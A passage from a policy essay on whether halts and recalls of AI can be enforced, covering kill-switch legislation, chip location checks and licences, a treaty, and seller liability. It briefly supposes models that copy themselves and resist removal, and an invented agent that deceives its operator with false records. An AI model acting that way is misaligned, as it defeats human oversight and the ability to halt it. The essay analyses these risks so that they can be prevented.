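| Smuggled AI chips | 28–100% | Export controls | Unclear | Four years so far | Perhaps 3% of the world's AI computing power |
| Spam-advertised goods | Card fees of 10% or more, against under 2% | Filtering email and removing websites | Complaints to card networks | About 30 days per account | Pharmacies, and a few software sellers |
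| Booters | $10–20 a month; no legal equivalent | Arrests and single takedowns | Closing many booters, or their main forum section | Days | Nearly all attacks, after 6 to 13 weeks |

Seizing servers and cutting network connections worked fastest, but the effect was brief where targets could rent new machines cheaply. Spam volume took about four months to recover after McColo lost its connections, and attacks for hire recovered sooner.

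Blocks on payments and supplies lasted longer when the trade depended on respectable companies. Advertisers left the pirate stations within weeks, while poker sites that were willing to deceive banks kept taking Americans' money for years. Sanctions also worked mainly through companies that wanted to obey the law, such as the wallet providers and website operators that dropped Tornado Cash.

Prosecuting sellers can close a business that depends on a few people, but publicity about prison sentences had no consistent effect on attacks for hire. Such publicity may even have backfired in online drug markets, where Collier and colleagues cite research that found higher revenue after a well-publicised sentence. Infiltration devastated the phone networks, but mainly because they sold secrecy.

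The effect of a legal substitute is hard to isolate because governments usually offered one while enforcing a ban. Radio 1 opened after most of the pirate stations had closed, and Spotify grew while courts were blocking pirate sites. Still, of these methods, only a substitute gives customers a reason to avoid illegal suppliers after the police stop enforcing the ban.

Covering a whole market at once mattered more than the method of enforcement. Blocking many pirate sites together worked better than blocking The Pirate Bay alone, and complaints about every seller of pirated software worked better than scattered complaints about pharmacies. China's ban on cryptocurrency mining left miners many other countries to move to. An AI halt would have the same weakness if it missed one large developer or one country willing to host the work.

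### Markets that nobody studied

This record probably makes enforcement look more successful than it was. Researchers could examine MaxiDed's accounts only because police had seized its servers, and EncroChat became famous because police broke into it. The table would not include a phone network that police never noticed, or a host that serves a few careful customers by referral.

The studies of spam and booters have the same problem to a lesser degree. McCoy and colleagues found sales programmes through shops that advertised and forums that recruited marketers. Researchers collected weekly totals from booters that had public websites. Private sellers may have carried on undisturbed, though their small size would have limited the harm they did.

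Enforcement also has successes that nobody can count, such as people who decided not to start a booter after reading about an arrest. But a halt to AI would have to deal with whoever remained, so the operators who survived undetected matter more here than the people who were deterred.

### How much leakage a pause could tolerate

Cutting spam in half is a success because it cuts the harm roughly in half. Whether an AI halt can succeed while some of the banned activity continues depends on how much harm that remaining activity can do.

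Whether a pause in training works depends mainly on how many chips one evader can use together. Epoch AI's figures for smuggling into China imply that the world has the equivalent of around 22 million H100 chips. A training run on 100,000 H100s would use less than 0.5% of that. So a pause could fail if 0.5% of chips escaped control and one developer had them all, but it might still work if 3% escaped, the share that smugglers have diverted, and those chips were scattered among a thousand firms.

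The limit gets stricter over time. Even at the slowest rate of improvement in Barnett's range, the same run would need only about 1,200 chips after four years, or roughly one in 18,000 of today's total. A pause of several months could therefore tolerate a few percent of chips going missing, provided inspectors could find any large cluster. A pause of several years could tolerate far less, unless it also slowed research into training methods.

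Inspectors would have one advantage over the police who chased booters. A booter that returns after 19 hours has lost less than a day's business, but a large training run takes weeks or months, so inspectors who find it three weeks late can still stop it before the model is finished.

### How much leakage a recall could tolerate

Some recalled models would do harm roughly in proportion to their use. If a regulator withdrew a chatbot because it gave bad medical advice, and 20% of its use continued, the recall would still prevent most of the harm. Past enforcement has sometimes come close to that 80% reduction, as when Tornado Cash lost about three-quarters of its deposits.

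A model that could help one person kill millions is different. Suppose 10,000 people have copies, and each independently has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999^n, where n is the number of people who still have a copy:

| Share of copies removed | Copies left | Chance of a catastrophe within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | Over 99.9% |
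| 50% | 5,000 | 99.3% |
| 99% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1.0% |

Under these invented figures, removing half the copies barely lowers the risk, and even recalling 99% of them leaves a risk that few people would accept. If each holder's chance were one in a million instead, the total risk would start at about 1%, and removing half the copies would halve it. Estimates of how many people would want to misuse the model and be able to therefore matter as much as the number of copies.

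The table is also too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people who keep their copies are no more dangerous than those who delete them. Law-abiding users would delete theirs first. If most of the danger came from 20 of the 10,000 people, and those 20 ignored the recall, removing the other 99.8% of copies would leave most of the danger in place.

If a model could copy itself to new machines and resist removal, a recall would have to eliminate every copy. Even an ordinary model could spread again from one surviving copy, since whoever had that copy could upload it after the authorities stopped looking.

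None of the methods in the comparison removed 99.9% of its target for long. China's ban on cryptocurrency mining came closest, but declared mining stayed at zero for only two months. An AI recall that complete is realistic only while the developer still holds the weights and nobody has stolen or published a copy.

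## Can buyers be given continuity without losing the ability to halt?

Most buyers who want protection against a cutoff would still accept some halts. A hospital that fears losing its AI in a trade dispute might willingly switch it off if the model turned out to be dangerous and every other hospital had to do the same. Governments could therefore make AI services reliable enough that fewer buyers want this protection, or make sure that protected systems can still be halted when many countries agree they should be.

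### Limits on American cutoffs

The US government can quickly cut off foreign customers and has few rules about when it may do so. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that Washington has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

Chavez thinks only the US government can fix this, because American companies have to obey American law whatever they have promised. Under Chavez's plan, the US could cut off an ally only on stated grounds, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users or stealing model weights. It would normally have to cite the law it was using and give the ally time to fix the problem. It would also have to try milder steps first, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover. Even a full cutoff would leave AI running in essential public services such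 as health care. Officials could move faster in narrowly defined emergencies.

An order against a whole model, like the one that took Fable offline in June, would have to be as narrow as possible. It might cover particular uses or institutions, but not all foreigners.

The exemption for public services could get in the way of a recall. If the danger is that customers will misuse a model, a hospital that uses it to read scans can probably keep it safely. But if the model might act on its own, leaving it running in thousands of hospitals would defeat the recall. Chavez's grounds also mostly concern misconduct by a customer, so Washington would need a separate rule for dangerous models. It could promise to withdraw a model from its allies only if it also withdrew the model from Americans. A genuine recall would pass that test. The June order would have failed because it applied only to foreigners,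 even though Anthropic switched the models off for everybody.

The laws that allow cutoffs are permanent, but a later president could drop the promise to use them sparingly. Chavez notes that President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office. Chavez would start by writing the limits into export deals, where breaking them would at least be embarrassing, and later ask Congress to make them law.

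The US has accepted limits of this kind before. After newspapers revealed in 2006 that the Treasury was collecting data on European bank transfers, the US eventually agreed to European oversight of each data request. It has also promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as the UAE keeps to agreed security terms. Officials call this promise "ironclad", but nobody has tested it yet.

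Even an imperfect promise could change what buyers do. A hospital group with the same costs as the German insurer in the earlier example would break even on protection at a 3% yearly chance of a cutoff. Suppose the chance is 5% without a promise and 1% if Washington keeps its word. The hospital group can then do without protection if it thinks Washington is more likely than not to keep its word. The insurer would gain less, because the plan concentrates on systems that the public depends on.

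Allied leaders reportedly discussed a similar "trusted partner" scheme at the G7 summit in June, days after the order. It would have restored access to the most advanced American models for vetted allies and companies. Reiners reports that US controls on these models have only tightened since then. Such a scheme would reduce demand for protection only among the governments it included, and would give those left out a new reason to buy their own systems.

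Suppliers can also withdraw a service without any government order. Chavez gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite network on its own initiative. Contracts that let customers move their work elsewhere would help with this without making a halt any harder.

### Shutdown powers in every country

A worldwide halt requires someone in each country to have the legal power to halt the AI running there. In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament tried to add such a power to a cybersecurity bill in 2026. Labour MP *Alex Sobel's amendment* would let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who proposed similar powers, called them a "vital safety net", according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

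*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on September 4 that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. A week later, the Cabinet Office rejected the "kill switch" amendments, telling the BBC that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, Slashdot, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British kill switch would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the US.

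The Cabinet Office is right that Britain can't stop a model running in California, but the amendments dealt with data centres in Britain, which nobody else has the legal authority to close. Every country could make the same argument, and if they all accepted it, no government would be able to carry out its part of a joint halt. A national shutdown power is much more useful if other countries have one too.

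In October the British government chose milder measures. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government proposed its own addition to the bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refuse to cooperate. With these powers the government might persuade a company to fix or withdraw a model, but that would take longer than an order to a data centre.

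Smith worries that they will also make companies slower to offer new models in Britain. He cites research finding that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a broader AI law could also cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). A country with an adequate model of its own would have less to fear from delayed or withheld releases.

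American legislators have introduced at least three bills on controlling or halting AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July with bipartisan support, would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down systems that might cause catastrophic damage (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*). The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents. A Republican congressman introduced an AI Emergency Button Act nine days later. California's governor has also issued an order to advance the creation of a kill switch.

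Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use these switches, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The June order was a poor model on all three points. The Commerce Department made the decision alone, applied the order to people based on their nationality, and gave Anthropic no details of the danger in its letter. A better law might give the decision to a named official with quick review by a judge, limit each order to a particular model or site, and specify the kinds of danger that justify one.

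Even with clear rules, an official needs a way to carry out the order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut an AI system's electricity at short notice. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Backup generators and batteries could also keep a site running, as they did in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection. The paper concludes that current proposals concentrate on who decides to stop a system and neglect how to do it.

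They illustrate this with an invented case that fits many sovereign products. A developer licenses its model to a medium-sized firm, which adapts it into an agent for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and feeds the firm false records, so the firm notices nothing. The developer can't stop it, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines. A law that placed duties only on developers would fail here and for every open-weight model that a buyer runs at home.

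The law could instead require whoever runs the system to have a working switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that the company or person able to stop a system often isn't its developer, and that the right switch depends on the incident. Disconnecting one chip does much less damage than closing a whole data centre, but it may not be enough if an agent has escaped. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that agents use.

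A national data centre could install something similar without giving any foreigner access to it. It could also copy a rule that OpenAI uses for its own agents. When OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The buyer would still be fully protected against a foreign cutoff, and its government could join a halt within the hour if it wanted to.

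A switch also gives attackers a target. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the American bill, arguing that it would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A hacker who could trigger a shutdown in every hospital at once could do great harm. That is a good reason to keep each switch local and off the public internet and to test it regularly, but a weaker reason to have no switch, since operators already need a way to turn off faulty machines.

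### Chips that report their location or need a licence

National powers to halt AI don't help if a government refuses to use them, so some researchers want to build controls into the chips. The mildest version is a location check. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. If a chip sold to a company in Malaysia can no longer reply that quickly to a trusted computer there, it has probably moved.

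As introduced in May 2025, the US Chip Security Act required sellers to build location checks into advanced chips before exporting them. It didn't require a way to turn the chips off, so honest buyers would lose some privacy but keep control of their chips. The checks would mainly help against smuggling, and inspectors could also use them to find large clusters they didn't know existed.

An operating licence, which someone has to keep renewing for a chip to work, goes much further. CNAS proposed one for advanced chips in 2024. According to Axios, CNAS says versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against people determined to get around it. Countries would also have to agree to put it in every advanced chip.

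For a buyer who fears a cutoff, a chip like this is worse than an ordinary hosted service. A national data centre with ordinary chips would keep running for years if the US turned hostile, but one that needed monthly licences from Washington would last a month at most. Many buyers would look for another supplier, and some already distrust American chips. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked or disabled remotely, and officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid them. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature and argued publicly against adding one. China also wanted to promote its own chip makers, so safety fears may not have been its only motive.

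Buyers would find it hard to switch suppliers in the next few years, because Huawei makes only a small fraction as much computing power as American companies sell. But the controls would take years to reach most data centres, and by then the alternatives may be better. A licence that one country controls might therefore drive customers away just as it began to be useful.

Sharing control of the licence could solve much of this problem. Suppose five governments or international bodies each hold a key, and a chip keeps running as long as at least three of them renew its licence. No single keyholder could cut a buyer off. If each independently had a 5% chance per year of trying to cut off a particular buyer for reasons of its own, the chance that three or more would do so would be about 0.1%. If each independently had a 90% chance of backing a worthwhile halt, three or more would back it 99%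 of the time, compared with 59% if all five had to agree.

Five close allies might all cut off the same country, so a buyer would care a lot about who held the keys. A mixed group would reassure buyers more but would be slower to agree. The US would also have to share a power it could otherwise have kept for itself, and the chips already installed would keep working without a licence.

### A halt agreed in advance

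Governments could also agree on the terms of a halt before they need one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty that relies on the US and China to bring in other countries, would require members to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and allow monitoring of it. Members would also ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and supervise those that use between 10^22 and 10^24.

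A cluster too small to register could hardly break the training limit, because sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed for ordinary training would need about five years to perform 10^24 calculations. A ministry wouldn't have to register a single server of eight H100s, but it would have to register one with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, which together are equivalent to about 20 H100s.

A national data centre would have to register, but it could keep running existing models to answer citizens' questions. Its own government would still run it, and no foreign company could switch it off. The government would give up secrecy about what the machines were doing and the right to train a large new model.

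A country that bought its own AI to escape foreign supervision may not want to admit foreign inspectors. The disconnected clouds that defence and intelligence agencies use would be especially hard to open to inspection. But inspectors wouldn't need to read the agencies' data, because power use and the traffic between chips can reveal a good deal about whether a site is training a model. A treaty could also exempt a few military sites if they were too small to matter, and require the chips entering them to be counted.

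Members could also cheat or leave. A centre with 10,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10^24 calculations in about three days, so annual inspections would be too infrequent to prevent this. But that limit is far below what the largest developers use today. The same centre would need two and a half years to match a three-month run on 100,000 chips, so other countries would have time to respond, at least until better training methods reduced the number of chips required.

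Countries would be more willing to join the treaty if it gave them something in return for inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return can expect help with peaceful nuclear power. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has also kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can buy reactor fuel from the reserve if it has kept to its inspection agreement. The reserve is meant to give countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs.

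An AI reserve might consist of data centres in several countries, whose operators promise to serve any member if its supplier withdraws. A hospital that lost access to an American model could move its work there within days, without buying its own machines. The reserve would stop during a joint halt, like everything else.

However, uranium keeps for decades, while AI chips and models go out of date within a few years, so members would have to keep paying to replace them. A reserve that offered only old models might not reassure anyone. It is also hard to show that the uranium reserve has persuaded any country to give up enrichment. But a reserve doesn't depend on one government's goodwill, so buyers who no longer trust American promises might find it more convincing.

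### Liability for sellers

Governments could also punish companies that sell AI as a way to defy a lawful halt. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach to file sharing in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It held that a company is liable for its users' copyright infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. Grokster had set out to attract former Napster users, and the court treated this as evidence of that aim. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could still sell a server that works without an internet connection, but it would be liable if it advertised the server as a way to keep a banned model running.

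The difficulty is deciding which orders are lawful. A 1996 EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, including some on Cuba. If the US government used sanctions like these to order a German seller to stop serving a customer, obeying might be illegal in Germany. A rule that punished resistance to any government's order would therefore be unworkable, and it would make buyers more afraid of foreign control. Lawmakers could limit the rule to orders from the country where the system runs and to joint halts that this country has accepted.

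Sellers could also stop mentioning regulators in their advertisements and go on selling the same machine to the same customers. Prosecutors would then need internal messages or conversations with customers to prove what a seller intended, as they often did with the sellers of police-proof phones. Liability would mostly affect companies that have offices and assets to lose. That would still be useful, since a large organisation is unlikely to buy an expensive server from an anonymous seller on a forum.

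Liability is harder to settle for publishers of open-weight models. A developer may publish a model for research, knowing that somebody will keep using it after a recall. If developers were liable for all such use, few would publish open-weight models, and buyers would depend even more on hosted services that a foreign government can cut off. Making developers liable only for publishing models that had failed an agreed safety test would do less damage and would target the releases that matter most for the ability to halt AI.

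### Where negotiations stand

No international agreement yet combines continuity with a way to halt. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The alerts would help governments decide when to halt, but these promises don't oblige anyone to stop.

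Britain wants something broader. On November 30 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain could propose a joint halt as part of human oversight and guaranteed access as part of beneficial use, but the announcement doesn't commit it to either.

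The G20 is a more promising place for this bargain than the G7, because China and several large buyers of foreign AI belong to it, but agreement will be harder to reach there. Reynolds's remark that no single country could pass an AI law suggests that Britain will wait for other countries before restricting its AI much further. If they also wait for Britain, the compact could end up as only a statement of principles.

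### Effects on demand and supply

The proposals differ in whether they make buyers less eager for AI that can resist a halt, or make such AI harder to get.

| Proposal | Effect on demand for resistance | Effect on supply of resistance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on American cutoffs | Lowers it among trusted allies | Little | A later president could drop them |
| Shutdown powers in each country | Little | Lowers it where governments use the powers | Governments can refuse |
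| Location checks on chips | May raise it slightly | Lowers it by exposing smuggling | Older chips lack them |
| Chip licences that one country controls | Raises it sharply | Lowers it for new chips | Buyers look for other suppliers |
| Chip licences under shared control | Could lower it | Lowers it for new chips | The US would have to share control |
| Treaty with inspections and a reserve | Could lower it | Lowers it by tracking large clusters | Needs the US and China |
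| Liability for sellers | Little | Lowers open sales | Sellers can change their advertising |

Only the treaty and shared chip licences could give buyers continuity while preserving the ability to halt, and they are also the furthest from existing. Limits on American cutoffs could come much sooner, but they would work best on buyers who haven't yet built their own systems. Europe, for example, kept Galileo even after the US stopped degrading GPS. National shutdown powers can also start with one country, and they would make a later treaty quicker to carry out. A licence that Washington alone controlled is the only proposal here that could easily do more harm than good, because it would confirm buyers' fears of being cut off.

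The US could try a small version of the bargain with the Emirates. It already promises them chips in exchange for security standards, audits and joint oversight. It could also ask them to stop large training runs whenever the US stopped its own, and in return it would give up the right to withhold chips over unrelated disputes. Other governments could watch whether both sides kept their word before asking for the same terms.
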